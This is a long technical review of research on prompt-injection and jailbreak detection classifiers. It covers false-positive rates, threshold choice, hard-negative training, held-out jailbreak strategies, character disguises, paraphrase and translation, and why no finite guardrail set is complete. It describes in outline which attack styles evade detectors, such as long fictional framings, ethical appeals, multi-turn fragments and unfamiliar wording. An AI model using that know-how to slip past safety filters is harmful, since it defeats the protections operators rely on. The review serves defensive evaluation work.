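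The share of harmless prompts the classifier would block in everyday use depends on how many resemble the public-corpus set, where the FPR was 31.4%. If 2% of a service's harmless prompts resembled that set and the rest resembled the main test, the overall FPR would be about 1.8%. At a security training company where 30% resembled that set, it would be about 10%. Shire and Kim don't estimate how common such prompts are, so an operator would need to measure this in its own traffic.

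Shire and Kim's keyword list caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test but flagged 22.9% of the 1,472 harmless prompts. People who write about attacks often quote the best-known phrases, which most of the attacks in this benchmark don't use.

Shire and Kim suggest that training on injections causes more over-blocking than general safety training does. They note that Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard flagged 15% and 18% of the whole over-blocking set, while their own DeBERTaV3 classifier flagged 38%. However, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard also missed more than half of the attacks, and a detector that flags few prompts will raise fewer false alarms. ProtectAI's model, which was trained to detect injections, is a counterexample. It caught 85.8% of the attacks, yet flagged fewer of the public-corpus prompts than any other detector in the table.

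### Is it the wording or the source?

To find the cause of the false alarms, Shire and Kim marked the public-corpus prompts that contain an explicit instruction pattern, such as asking the model to act as someone, imagine a situation or run a script. DeBERTaV3 flagged 59.1% of these and 24.7% of the rest. The difference remained within a single collection, LMSYS. Among its prompts that weren't about AI, DeBERTaV3 flagged 62.7% of those with a pattern and 38.3% of those without.

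This kind of structure is a strong risk factor for over-blocking. Shire and Kim call it the dominant driver, but their percentages imply that only about a fifth of the public-corpus prompts contain one of these patterns, and that more than 60% of the false alarms were on prompts without one. Training the classifier to accept role-play requests would therefore leave most of the false alarms in place.

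The source of a prompt also mattered. DeBERTaV3 flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, and 4.7% of those from Dolly, a set of instructions from the company Databricks. The source still had an effect after Shire and Kim controlled for instruction patterns. The classifier did worst on LMSYS, the only one of the three collections missing from its training data, which included rewritten prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly.

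The classifiers may also flag some harmless prompts because they are unpolished. GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased every harmless prompt in the training data, so the classifiers had never seen one in a real user's own words, and the LMSYS prompts are verbatim. DistilBERT flagged almost no harmless medical or financial text from outside collections, so unfamiliar text isn't always a problem, but that text is also tidier than a chatbot conversation. Shire and Kim did not test the classifiers on LMSYS prompts about cooking or travel, which would help separate the effect of style from that of subject.

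### Why a higher threshold does not solve it

Most false alarms have scores well above 0.5, so an operator could not remove most of them by raising the threshold slightly. In one training run, DeBERTaV3 gave 32.1% of the 1,472 harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 62.8% a score of at most 0.1. Only about 5% were in between.

Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for all three of their own classifiers, looking for one that kept F1 on the main test at or above 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the public-corpus prompts. An F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of at least 90.5%, even with perfect precision. No threshold met both conditions in any of the five training runs.

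| Classifier | Lowest average FPR on public-corpus prompts with F1 of at least 0.95 | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | 22.6% | 15.0% to 31.1% |
| DistilBERT | 27.7% | 12.3% to 38.8% |
| Word frequencies | 24.1% | Same result each time |

A higher threshold does reduce false alarms, then, but not by enough. An operator who could accept missing more attacks would have more room. When Shire and Kim dropped the F1 condition and chose the threshold using the labels of the harmless prompts themselves, DistilBERT could get the FPR on the whole over-blocking set below 10%, with a recall of 78.9% on the main test. (The paper's figures for DeBERTaV3 in this exercise contradict each other.)

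The best threshold also varied greatly between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Shire and Kim chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a validation set of prompts not used for training or testing. The five DeBERTaV3 runs gave thresholds of 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. For DistilBERT, the thresholds ranged from 0.112 to 0.664.

Very few prompts in the validation set have middling scores, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 changes only a handful of verdicts, and a couple of prompts can decide which threshold scores best. F1 on the main test hardly varied between runs. Still, a developer who retrains a classifier shouldn't keep the old threshold without testing it again. F1 on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to the threshold, because the prompts that cause over-blocking barely affect it.

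Temperature scaling can't reduce false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 either, because it never changes which logit is larger. It roughly halved DeBERTaV3's calibration error but didn't change the number of false alarms at that threshold.

### Hard negatives work on prompts like themselves

The obvious remedy is to train on hard negatives. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data and retrained DeBERTaV3 and DistilBERT five times each. They checked that none of the new prompts appeared in the test sets.

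| | FPR without hard negatives | FPR with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, prompts written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTaV3, public-corpus prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT, prompts written for the test | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, public-corpus prompts | 46.1% | 39.0% |

On the prompts written for the test, the problem almost disappeared. On the public-corpus prompts, DeBERTaV3 did not improve, and DistilBERT's improvement was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.13 across the five runs). F1 on the main test stayed the same, but F1 on prompts from specialised fields fell slightly, from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTaV3.

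This is most likely because the hard negatives resemble the 600 prompts written for the test much more than they resemble real users' messages. The classifiers learned to recognise that kind of text as harmless without learning the difference between discussing an attack and attempting one. A developer who tested only on those 600 prompts would have concluded that 419 examples had solved over-blocking. Good results on NotInject after Li and Liu's remedy may likewise not carry over to real users' messages.

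Adding more hard negatives of the same kind didn't help. Shire and Kim tried 100, 200, 300 and 419, and the rate on public-corpus prompts showed no trend. They didn't try hard negatives from LMSYS or a similar source, which would be the natural next experiment. Their result shows only that hard negatives need to resemble the prompts the classifier will receive, not that they can't work.

Adding harmless prompts to the training data can also make a classifier miss attacks. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) describes several attempts to balance the training data of a DeBERTaV3 classifier. One version added about 13,000 conversational harmless prompts, and recall on injections fell so badly that Addagada withdrew it. The next version instead added 13,827 attacks and harmful prompts to the original data. Recall on three sets of difficult injections rose from 47–58% to 79–91%, but the false positive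 rate on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, rose from 35.0% to 47.4%. Addagada reports these as single outcomes, not controlled experiments, but they show that changing the training mix can easily reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

### New formats, new subjects and disguised text

Classifiers can mistake the format of a prompt for a sign of an attack, just as they can with a single word. Before Semalith, Addagada trained classifiers on synthetic attacks against AI agents. The classifiers flagged 96.5% of the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests to AI agents. Addagada blames the synthetic attacks. The classifiers had presumably learned to treat any request in that style as malicious.

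Shire and Kim reformatted 333 of their security-related harmless prompts in three ways to test the effect of format. DeBERTaV3 flagged 71.9% of them when wrapped in JSON, 79.6% when surrounded by other text, and 91.8% when preceded by text resembling a system prompt. It had flagged about 38% of the full over-blocking set in its original form, so reformatting roughly doubled the rate. The 91.8% figure is the least reliable, because adding text like a system prompt to a user's message could make it a real injection attempt, and nobody independently checked the labels after the change.

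Among the other detectors, Llama Guard flagged 22.2% of the harmless prompts across the three formats combined, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 33.2%, ProtectAI's model flagged 45.3% and DeBERTa-PI flagged all of them. Since all these prompts contained security language, the test doesn't measure how often a detector would flag an ordinary product description in JSON.

Changes in subject matter caused classifiers to block harmless prompts and miss attacks. Shire and Kim tested four fields, with 250 harmless prompts and 250 attacks in each. The harmless prompts came from specialist collections, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks in each field's vocabulary.

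| Field | DistilBERT FPR | DistilBERT recall | Word-frequency FPR | Word-frequency recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Law | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Computer code | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

Both classifiers flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal texts, which came from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. DistilBERT's rate varied so much between training runs (a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points) that its average is unreliable, but the word-frequency model gives the same result every time. Formal language about rules and obligations, which is common in legal writing, may have caused these false positives.

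On code, DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks while raising few false alarms. The word-frequency model caught 91.6% of the same attacks, so they contained recognisable wording. The paper doesn't break down DeBERTaV3's results by field, but the model's overall F1 of 0.960 implies that it caught at least 69% of the attacks in code. The failure is therefore probably a weakness of DistilBERT, not of encoders in general.

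The last part of PIDS-Bench has 405 attacks with character-level disguises, such as altered spellings. DistilBERT caught 98.8% of them, DeBERTaV3 98.7% and the word-frequency model 96.5%. The training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so these results don't measure how the classifiers would handle a new one. Prompt Guard 2 caught 32.4%, compared with 36.9% on the main test, which suggests that the disguises were a minor reason for its misses.

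### Does Prompt Guard 2 flag 0.4% or 98% of harmless prompts?

Published false-positive rates for the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 differ enormously.

| Who ran the test | Harmless prompts | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Fomin | Mixed public datasets, including emails and instructions | 0.4% |
| *Surface Heuristics* | Ordinary prompts from PINT and WildGuard | 7.4% |
| *Surface Heuristics* | NotInject prompts with three trigger words | 11.5% |
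| Shire and Kim | Security-related prompts from public collections | 10.2% |
| Shire and Kim | Security-related prompts written for the test | 22.3% |
| Addagada | Harmless agent tasks from AgentHarm | 96% |
| Addagada | Harmless conversations from ToxicChat | 98% |

Differences in how difficult the prompts were may explain the range from 0.4% to 22.3%. Fomin used mostly everyday text, while Shire and Kim looked for prompts that resemble attacks.

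It can't easily explain the 96% and 98%. ToxicChat consists of real users' messages to a chatbot, most of them unremarkable. Shire and Kim's public-corpus set also consists mainly of real users' messages, but these were selected to be more suspicious than average, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged about one in ten. It would be very strange for the same model to flag nearly every message in ToxicChat, which is the easier set. A difference in labels wouldn't explain the figures either, because a few wrongly labelled prompts can't turn a low rate into 98%.

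Addagada's other results suggest that Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost every prompt in this test, harmful or not. The BeaverTails set contains 1,234 prompts, of which 532 are harmless. A detector that flagged them all would be right 702 times, and Prompt Guard 2 was right 704 times. It also beat Semalith on HarmBench, which contains plain harmful requests that Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to let through. However, the model missed more than half of the attacks in Fomin's test and in Shire and Kim's.

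Addagada writes that Prompt Guard 2 was designed to catch everything and flag everything. This conflicts with Meta's account that it narrowed the model's scope to reduce false positives.

The most likely cause is a mistake in the test setup. If the software had swapped the "benign" and "malicious" labels, a model that flags 2% to 4% of harmless prompts would appear to flag 96% to 98% of them, and to catch most plain harmful requests. A threshold very close to zero could have a similar effect. The paper doesn't give the threshold or the label mapping for Prompt Guard 2, so we can't tell which of these happened, if either did. Rerunning the model on ToxicChat with its documented settings would be a quick way to find out.

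The comparison on AgentHarm has a second problem, which is that the test overlaps with Semalith's training data. Addagada reports that Semalith flagged none of the 208 harmless tasks, but also discloses 169 matches between those tasks and the training data. The paper describes this as contamination of 0.22%, which is 169 divided by the 76,204 prompts in the training data. But if the 169 matches are all different tasks, 81% of the harmless tasks had a match in the training data, and the perfect score would be weak evidence that Semalith avoids flagging unfamiliar harmless requests.

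## Do classifiers catch new kinds of jailbreak and reworded ones?

Classifiers tend to flag unfamiliar harmless prompts and miss unfamiliar attacks. An attack can be unfamiliar because its strategy is absent from the training data. For example, a classifier trained only on role-play scripts may receive a prompt arguing that the model has a moral duty to break its rules. An attack can also use a familiar strategy in a new form, such as a role-play script translated into Portuguese or pasted into a spreadsheet. A classifier that has learned what role-play jailbreaks have in common might catch the translation but still miss the moral argument. One that has memorised typical English phrases could miss both.

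Most tests don't separate new jailbreak strategies from new wording. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training, its jailbreak prompts differed from the training prompts in strategy, wording, subject and format, and the harmless prompts often differed too. Any of these differences could have lowered the score. A test of new strategies should leave one strategy out of training and keep everything else the same. A test of rewording should use the same prompts and change only how they express the request.

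### Leaving out one type of jailbreak

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* reports how well a classifier detects types of jailbreak left out of its training data. The researchers had 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts, nearly all from one earlier collection. They first fine-tuned BERT-base, the 110-million-parameter version of Google's encoder, on 30 random splits of the data, and its average recall was 98.3%. Then, for each of five types of jailbreak, they left that type out of training and tested the classifier on it.

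| Type left out of training | Recall on that type |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to act as a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming that a privileged mode is switched on | 100% |
| Asking the model to simulate being jailbroken | 96% |
| Asking the model to play a character | 96% |
| Appealing to ethics | 92% |

These are good results. The worst was on ethical appeals, where the classifier missed 8% of prompts, nearly five times its miss rate on familiar types. This is probably because no related type remained in the training data when the researchers left ethical appeals out. The superior-model, privileged-mode and simulated-jailbreak prompts all belong to a group that the paper calls "privilege escalation", so when the researchers left out one of these types, the other two remained. The classifier's AUC on ethical appeals was still 0.99, so it ranked them above almost all harmless prompts,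 but some scored too low to be flagged.

The paper concludes that the more distinct a strategy is, the less likely a classifier is to detect it. This is plausible, but five results are weak evidence for it. The classifier detected simulated jailbreaks no better than character role-play, even though its training data included two types similar to simulated jailbreaks. Character role-play is also the most common type, so leaving it out shrank the training set the most. The paper doesn't report the number of test prompts of each type. If there were only 25 of a type, the difference between 92% and 96% would be a single prompt.

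The left-out types may also not have been entirely new to the classifier, because any example whose type was missed during labelling would have stayed in the training data. People had labelled only a small part of the data by strategy, with 272 labels, ten of them for ethical appeals. The researchers trained other BERT models on those labels to label the remaining jailbreaks. They report an accuracy above 80% for every type, but this is weak evidence that the models could recognise a rare one. At least 112 of the hand-labelled prompts were character role-play, so a model that never assigned the "ethical appeal" label would have been right more than 90% of the time.

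Jailbreaks of different types can also share vocabulary. In the paper's keyword analysis, "OpenAI", "ethical" and "guidelines" are among the most frequent words in the jailbreaks, and references to OpenAI help distinguish them from other prompts. A classifier could therefore recognise a type left out of training by words it had learned from the others. The harmless prompts in training and testing also came from the same pool. The results apply best to new strategies written in a familiar style, and new vocabulary would probably make a strategy harder to catch.

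### A test in which flagging everything wins

Majhi and colleagues tested classifiers on five held-out sources, which they describe as a test of unfamiliar attack strategies. DeBERTaV3 had an F1 of 0.645, while Mamba-130M had 0.981. Mamba is a text-generating model that reads from left to right and updates a fixed-size summary at each token, instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Majhi and colleagues conclude that Mamba transfers to unseen strategies because it captures the intent behind an attack as well as its wording.

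The F1 score doesn't support this conclusion. The test had 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 0.985, which is higher than Mamba's.

We can work out Mamba's false alarms from its precision of 98.7% and its recall of 97.5%. It caught 97.5% of 3,196 attacks, or about 3,116. If $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $P$ the precision, then

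$$FP = TP\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right) = 3{,}116\left(\frac{1}{0.987}-1\right)\approx 41$$

An appendix to the paper confirms this, reporting that Mamba correctly passed 58% of the 100 harmless prompts and so flagged 42. (The difference of one comes from rounding.) With so few harmless prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 33% to 52%. On the random split, where every source appeared in training, Mamba's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of only about 4%.

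The same calculation gives approximate false-positive rates for the other detectors.

| Detector | F1 | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 0.985 | 100% | 100% |
| First Prompt Guard | 0.984 | 100% | 100% |
| Mamba-130M | 0.981 | 97.5% | 42% |
| WildGuard | 0.899 | 82.7% | About 40% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.795 | 66.5% | About 21% |
| DeBERTaV3 | 0.645 | 47.9% | About 19% |
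| LightGBM (word frequencies) | 0.412 | 26.0% | About 3% |

The detectors with higher F1 scores also flag more harmless prompts. Meta's first Prompt Guard has almost the same F1 score as Mamba and flagged all 100 harmless prompts. Majhi and colleagues counted its "injection" label as an attack, but Meta meant that label for third-party text. Users' own requests are usually instructions, so the label probably applies to nearly anything they type.

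Mamba separated attacks from harmless prompts better than chance. It is harder to tell whether it did so better than DeBERTaV3, because lowering DeBERTaV3's threshold would have caught more attacks and raised more false alarms. A fair comparison would use AUC or recall at a fixed FPR, which the paper doesn't report for this test. All 100 harmless prompts also come from JailbreakBench and deal with themes similar to those of its harmful prompts, so Mamba's false-positive rate of 42% on them doesn't mean that it would block 42% of ordinary requests.

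### Were the held-out sources really new?

Mamba may have had an advantage from training on prompts from the held-out sources. Majhi and colleagues used a single version of Mamba for all their tests. They trained it first on hate speech, toxic comments and personal data, and then on jailbreaks and disguised prompts. Its F1 on the held-out sources was 0.106 after the first phase and 0.981 after the second. If the jailbreaks in the second phase came from the random split, they included prompts from all nine sources, including the five that were supposed to be new. The paper doesn't make clear whether they came from that split, but the rise in F1 would be less surprising if they did.

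DeBERTaV3's results show how much difference this could make. In an appendix, Majhi and colleagues report that it reached an F1 of 0.969 on the same five sources when they trained it on the random split. They present this as a cross-evaluation because they didn't train it on the four-source training set. However, the random split puts 70% of each source's prompts into training, so roughly 70% of the test prompts should also have been in the training data. The score therefore mostly shows that DeBERTaV3 can learn to flag prompts it was trained on.

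The results also depend on the many plain harmful requests in the five sources. ProtectAI's prompt-injection classifier had an F1 of 0.004 on the test, so it caught almost nothing, just as it caught none of the harmful requests in Fomin's study. When a classifier that learned to detect tricks misses a plain harmful request, the reason is that the test defines an attack differently, not that the request uses a new jailbreak strategy. DeBERTaV3's recall of 47.9% thus combines missed plain requests with missed jailbreaks, and we can't use it to estimate how often the model would miss a new kind of jailbreak.

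The study is also less reliable because Llama Guard 3-1B, a content filter, has an F1 of exactly zero on all three of its main tests. Majhi and colleagues say this is correct and not a parsing error, because their data consists mainly of tricks whose surface content isn't harmful. That might explain a low score on the random split, but the held-out sources are full of the plain harmful requests that Llama Guard is supposed to catch. Shire and Kim found that the same model caught 42% of attacks even in a set of prompt injections. A mistake in the prompt format or in reading the model's output seems much more likely than the model missing 3,196 attacks without catching one.

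The study does show that a classifier can be confident when it misses an unfamiliar attack. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees that use word frequencies, gave most of the held-out attacks a low score. A middling score would have let an operator send them for a second check. Majhi and colleagues say that 2,307 attacks, or 72.2%, scored low enough for their system to pass them without a further check. This figure is too high, because the system sent at least 397 of those attacks to Mamba, which caught them, but the corrected share could still be as high as 60%. The likely reason for the low scores is that a word-frequency classifier ignores words that were missing from its training data, so an attack made up of such words resembles a harmless prompt.

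### Familiar attacks from an unfamiliar source

A classifier can lose much of its recall even when the attack strategy hasn't changed. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a set of prompt injections from the company deepset. They tested the detectors on other prompts from those three sources and on three mixtures of prompts from elsewhere, and repeated this with three different splits of the training data.

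On the familiar sources, DeBERTa-base had an average recall of 94.5% at an FPR of 5%. At the same FPR, its recall was 52.2% on a mixture of harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless instructions from Alpaca. A new strategy can't easily explain the fall of 42 percentage points, because the classifier had trained on the same kind of plain harmful request from AdvBench, and neither can hard negatives, because Alpaca's instructions are ordinary and shouldn't resemble attacks. Differences in subject, phrasing or style could have caused it, but the test can't separate them because the HarmBench requests aren't rewordings of the AdvBench ones.

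The best detector also changed with the test. A word-frequency model did much worse than DeBERTa on the familiar sources, with a macro F1 of 0.60 against 0.93. But on a mixture of prompt injections and NotInject's harmless prompts, the word-frequency model had the highest macro F1 of any detector, about 0.81. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that the attacks in this mixture have distinctive wording. When they compared recall at an FPR of 5% on the same mixture, DeBERTa was ahead, with an average of 60.0% against 54.5%. That average is very unreliable, however, because its standard deviation across the three splits was 36.9 percentage points.

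The largest mixture was a prompt-injection benchmark from the company Qualifire, with 1,993 attacks and as many harmless prompts. On it, the two detectors that Akinrele and Gowda single out caught 23.6% and 30.5% of the attacks at an FPR of 5%. The better one combined RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, with hand-written rules for spotting signs of an attack, such as attempts to override instructions. The rules helped a little in some tests and hardly at all in others.

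These classifiers had very little training data. PangolinGuard's training set was almost 90 times as large, and a classifier trained on more sources might lose less recall on a new one. But the problem also occurs with larger training sets. Akinrele and Gowda also tested ProtectAI v2 without retraining it, and on the mixture with NotInject it caught 0.3% of the attacks at an FPR of 5%. As in Liu's tests, a good score on one mixture did not reliably predict a good score on another.

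### Keeping the meaning and changing the characters

Majhi and colleagues also tested how classifiers handle prompts whose characters change but whose meaning doesn't. They took the 5,924 test prompts from their random split, both attacks and harmless ones, and used software to alter some of the characters, keeping each prompt's label. Any change in a classifier's results must therefore come from the altered characters.

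| | DeBERTaV3, original | DeBERTaV3, altered | Gemma-2B, original | Gemma-2B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.963 | 0.684 | 0.974 | 0.687 |
| Recall | 95.5% | 86.2% | 97.1% | 55.7% |
| FPR (calculated from precision and recall) | About 3% | About 76% | About 3% | About 7% |

The two models had almost the same F1 for opposite reasons. DeBERTaV3 still caught most of the attacks, but it also flagged about three-quarters of the harmless prompts, so it must have associated strange characters with attacks. Gemma-2B raised few false alarms but missed nearly half of the attacks. DeBERTaV3's false alarms may matter less in practice, because few ordinary users send text this heavily altered, but they suggest that it might also flag harmless prompts with careless typos.

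Majhi and colleagues' claim that word-frequency classifiers cope much better with altered text is unreliable, because they report two conflicting scores for LightGBM. Its F1 on altered prompts is 0.948 in the main results, 26 percentage points above Gemma-2B, but 0.346 in an appendix, which describes the classifier and test as the same. The higher score most likely comes from a version trained on altered prompts, since another appendix lists a separate threshold for LightGBM on this data. If the lower score is the right one for a classifier trained on normal text, LightGBM did far worse than both transformers.

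Training on altered text seems to help classifiers with alterations of the same kind. Mamba, which was trained on altered prompts, had an F1 of 0.927 on prompts of that kind. Similarly, Shire and Kim's classifiers had high recall on the disguises they were trained on.

### Paraphrase, translation and format

Unlike altered characters, which change the tokens but leave the words recognisable to a person, a paraphrase changes the words themselves. The BERT study of left-out types used paraphrases only as additional training material. The researchers translated prompts into Spanish and back, then replaced some words with synonyms. Adding these versions to the training data improved accuracy in early experiments, but the researchers didn't compare recall on original and reworded versions of the same attacks. If they created the reworded versions before splitting the data at random, leakage may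 have inflated the recall of 98.3% on familiar types.

To test properly whether a classifier handles rewording, an experimenter would take attacks and harmless prompts that it classifies correctly, reword each one, and have people check that the request hasn't changed. The experimenter would then run the classifier at the same threshold and count how many attacks it now misses and how many harmless prompts it now flags. The harmless prompts matter because a classifier can keep a high recall just by flagging anything unusual, as DeBERTaV3's results on altered characters show.

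Meta's tests of Prompt Guard 2 come close to this design for translation. Adding machine translations lowered the AUC of the 86-million-parameter version only from 0.998 to 0.995, which suggests that a classifier built on a multilingual encoder can recognise much the same attacks in another language. But a classifier with an AUC that high can still have low recall at 1% FPR, and machine translations may differ from what a native speaker would write.

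The smaller version, which lacks multilingual pretraining, did noticeably worse on the translated test. ModernBERT's pretraining data is also mostly English, so a classifier built on it will probably have similar trouble with translated attacks. mmBERT should be a better base, but multilingual pretraining doesn't guarantee that jailbreak detection will transfer to a language missing from the fine-tuning data.

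Changing an attack's format can affect detection even when its wording stays the same. In Liu's tests, training PIGuard on the exact wording of InjecAgent attacks did not measurably help it detect them inside tool outputs. Shire and Kim's DeBERTaV3 classifier flagged more harmless prompts after reformatting, and their DistilBERT classifier missed many attacks in computer code.

### What GLiGuard misses

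Few developers publish an analysis of the prompts their classifiers miss, and overall scores don't show what those prompts have in common. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) include such an analysis in *GLiGuard* for their own model, a classifier they built on DeBERTaV3-base at the company Fastino Labs. It detects harmful content as well as jailbreaks. The model reads a list of possible labels followed by the prompt, and scores all the labels in a single forward pass. The labels include 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies, such as role-play, hypothetical scenarios and attempts to override instructions.

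Zaratiana and colleagues read a sample of GLiGuard's errors on five public benchmarks. Several of the harmful prompts it missed hid the request inside an elaborate story or persona. Others used indirect wording with no obviously dangerous terms, or asked for harmful misinformation as if it were an ordinary writing task. Some were harmful only in the context of an earlier conversation.

GLiGuard's training data covered the strategy used in the fictional prompts. It was trained on WildGuardTrain, a public safety dataset, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had labeled each unsafe prompt with a jailbreak strategy from a list that includes role-play. A classifier trained on this strategy can still miss a particular story. Zaratiana and colleagues suggest that a long, sophisticated narrative dilutes the signs of harm. This is reasonable, but they didn't test the same request in stories of different lengths,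 so something else about the long stories could explain the misses.

GLiGuard's separate output for jailbreak strategies barely improved its verdicts. When Zaratiana and colleagues flagged every prompt for which the model predicted a strategy, average F1 across the five benchmarks rose from 87.0% to 87.2%. F1 rose by 2.7 percentage points on HarmBench but fell by the same amount on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where the rule caused more false alarms. They left the rule out of the default version. GPT-4.1 supplied all the strategy labels, so errors in those labels may have limited the benefit.

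The analysis doesn't count each type of miss, so we can't tell what share of them fiction causes. Zaratiana and colleagues argue that many of the apparent misses are errors in the benchmarks. Some prompts labelled as unsafe use violent language figuratively, ask how to avoid breaking the law, or describe a sports injury. Others are short fragments of a conversation, labelled by someone who had read all of it.

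The argument about fragments is sound, although developers have an interest in blaming the labels. If a user's message only confirms something from an earlier turn, the message alone doesn't show what the user confirmed, so retraining a classifier that reads nothing else can't fix the problem. A real service that sends its classifier one message at a time will have the same limit, so these attacks will still get through, even if they are an unfair test of the model.

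Majhi and colleagues tested two word-frequency classifiers on 500 artificial five-message conversations that began mildly and ended with a known attack. The classifiers read each message separately. LightGBM flagged at least one message in every conversation, and in 96% of them it flagged one before the final message. The other classifier, a linear model, flagged nothing in 4% of the conversations and only the final message in another 71%. Majhi and colleagues acknowledge that LightGBM's perfect result partly reflects the fixed templates they used to write the conversations. A classifier that flags mild early messages may well flag a student's ordinary questions too, but they tested no harmless conversations, so how often that would happen is unknown.

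### Why no finite set of guardrails is complete

Developers can respond to each kind of miss by adding training examples or another guardrail. Vassilev (2026) proved that this process never ends, because for every finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats it.

The theorem implies that every finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt, though the prompt may differ from set to set. A developer who finds that prompt can add a guardrail that catches it, but the larger set is still finite, so another prompt must exist that defeats the new set. The theorem can apply only to guardrails that leave the main model usable, since no prompt could get past a guardrail that blocked everything.

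The theorem shows that some undetected prompt exists, but not how rare such prompts are or how much work it takes to find one. It applies equally to a classifier that misses half of all attacks and one that misses one in a billion. An attacker sending prompts at random would need about 2 attempts on average to get an attack past the first classifier and about a billion to get one past the second. The theorem therefore rules out any claim that a product stops every possible attack, but it is not an argument against using a classifier.

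The tests of left-out types and held-out sources used prompts that nobody had adapted to the classifier under test. Real attackers choose their prompts deliberately, and attacks in published tests have defeated detectors of this kind, including one built on ModernBERT (Hackett et al., 2025). The classifier caught 92% of the ethical appeals it was tested on, but that doesn't mean a determined attacker would fail 92% of the time.

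## Where should the threshold be set?

Lowering the threshold makes a classifier catch more attacks but also block more harmless prompts. The best threshold depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does, and an operator can't learn either from a benchmark score.

### Why rare attacks mean many false alarms

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1%, so it catches 950 attacks and flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Its precision is

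$$\frac{950}{950+9{,}990}\approx 8.7\%$$

The service therefore gets more than ten false alarms for every attack it catches. On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, the same classifier would catch 950 attacks and raise 10 false alarms, for a precision of 99%. Precision is lower in the service because harmless prompts far outnumber attacks there, even though the classifier's error rates are the same.

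If the FPR were 0.1% with the same recall, the false alarms would fall to 999 and precision would rise to 48.7%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are attacks (the base rate), $R$ is recall and $F$ is the FPR, then

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{R}{F}$$

For 90% precision, the classifier must correctly flag nine jailbreak prompts for every harmless prompt it flags. At this base rate and recall, it can wrongly flag at most about one in 9,500 harmless prompts.

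How much low precision matters depends on what happens to the flagged prompts. If people review them, they must read 10,940 prompts a day to find 950 attacks. If the application blocks them automatically, the FPR matters more to users than precision does. Someone who sends 20 harmless prompts a day has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block at an FPR of 1%, and a 2% chance at 0.1%. These figures assume false alarms are spread randomly across users. In practice, they will mostly affect people who work on subjects such as security, who may be blocked many times a day.

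### One BERT classifier at two thresholds

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic text. This task differs from detecting jailbreaks but has the same trade-off. They tested the model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from Toxigen, a dataset of machine-generated text about hate speech. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper.

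| Threshold | Harmful records caught | Harmless records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| 0.13 | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 |

The lower threshold catches the last 14 harmful records but adds 53 false alarms. If these rates held in the service with a million prompts a day, the lower threshold would catch 140 more attacks and block about 529,000 more harmless prompts, or roughly 3,800 for each extra attack caught.

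The 100% recall is also less impressive than it looks, because Kezins and colleagues set the lower threshold at the lowest score among the 100 harmful records, so the classifier was bound to catch them all. Even a new harmful record from the same source would have about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below all 100 and being missed.

Catching every harmful record meant flagging far more harmless ones with some models than with others. A classifier built on GPT-2, an older text-generating model, had to flag 83% of the harmless records, while one built on Llama-3.1-8B flagged only 3%. The classifier determines which trade-offs between missing harmful inputs and flagging harmless ones are possible, and setting the threshold only selects one of them. Shire and Kim's DeBERTaV3 classifier, for example, had no threshold that kept both kinds of error within the limits they wanted.

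### What does a formal guarantee cover?

Kezins and colleagues also tried to prove that their classifiers would flag harmful text that nobody had tested. The proof covers only the last step, in which the classification head turns the pooled vector $x$ into a score $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts the logit $w\cdot x+b$ into a number between 0 and 1, and a higher logit always gives a higher score.

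They ran 10,000 harmful Toxigen records through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting vectors, with a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each coordinate. (They rotated the axes first to make the box fit more tightly, which doesn't change the scores.) The lowest logit anywhere in the box is

$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)+b$$

Suppose there are only two coordinates, with weights of 2 and −1 and $b=0$. In the box, the first coordinate runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1. The logit is lowest when both coordinates are 1, which gives $2-1=1$ and a score of 0.73. This is above the threshold of 0.48, so the classifier flags every vector in the box.

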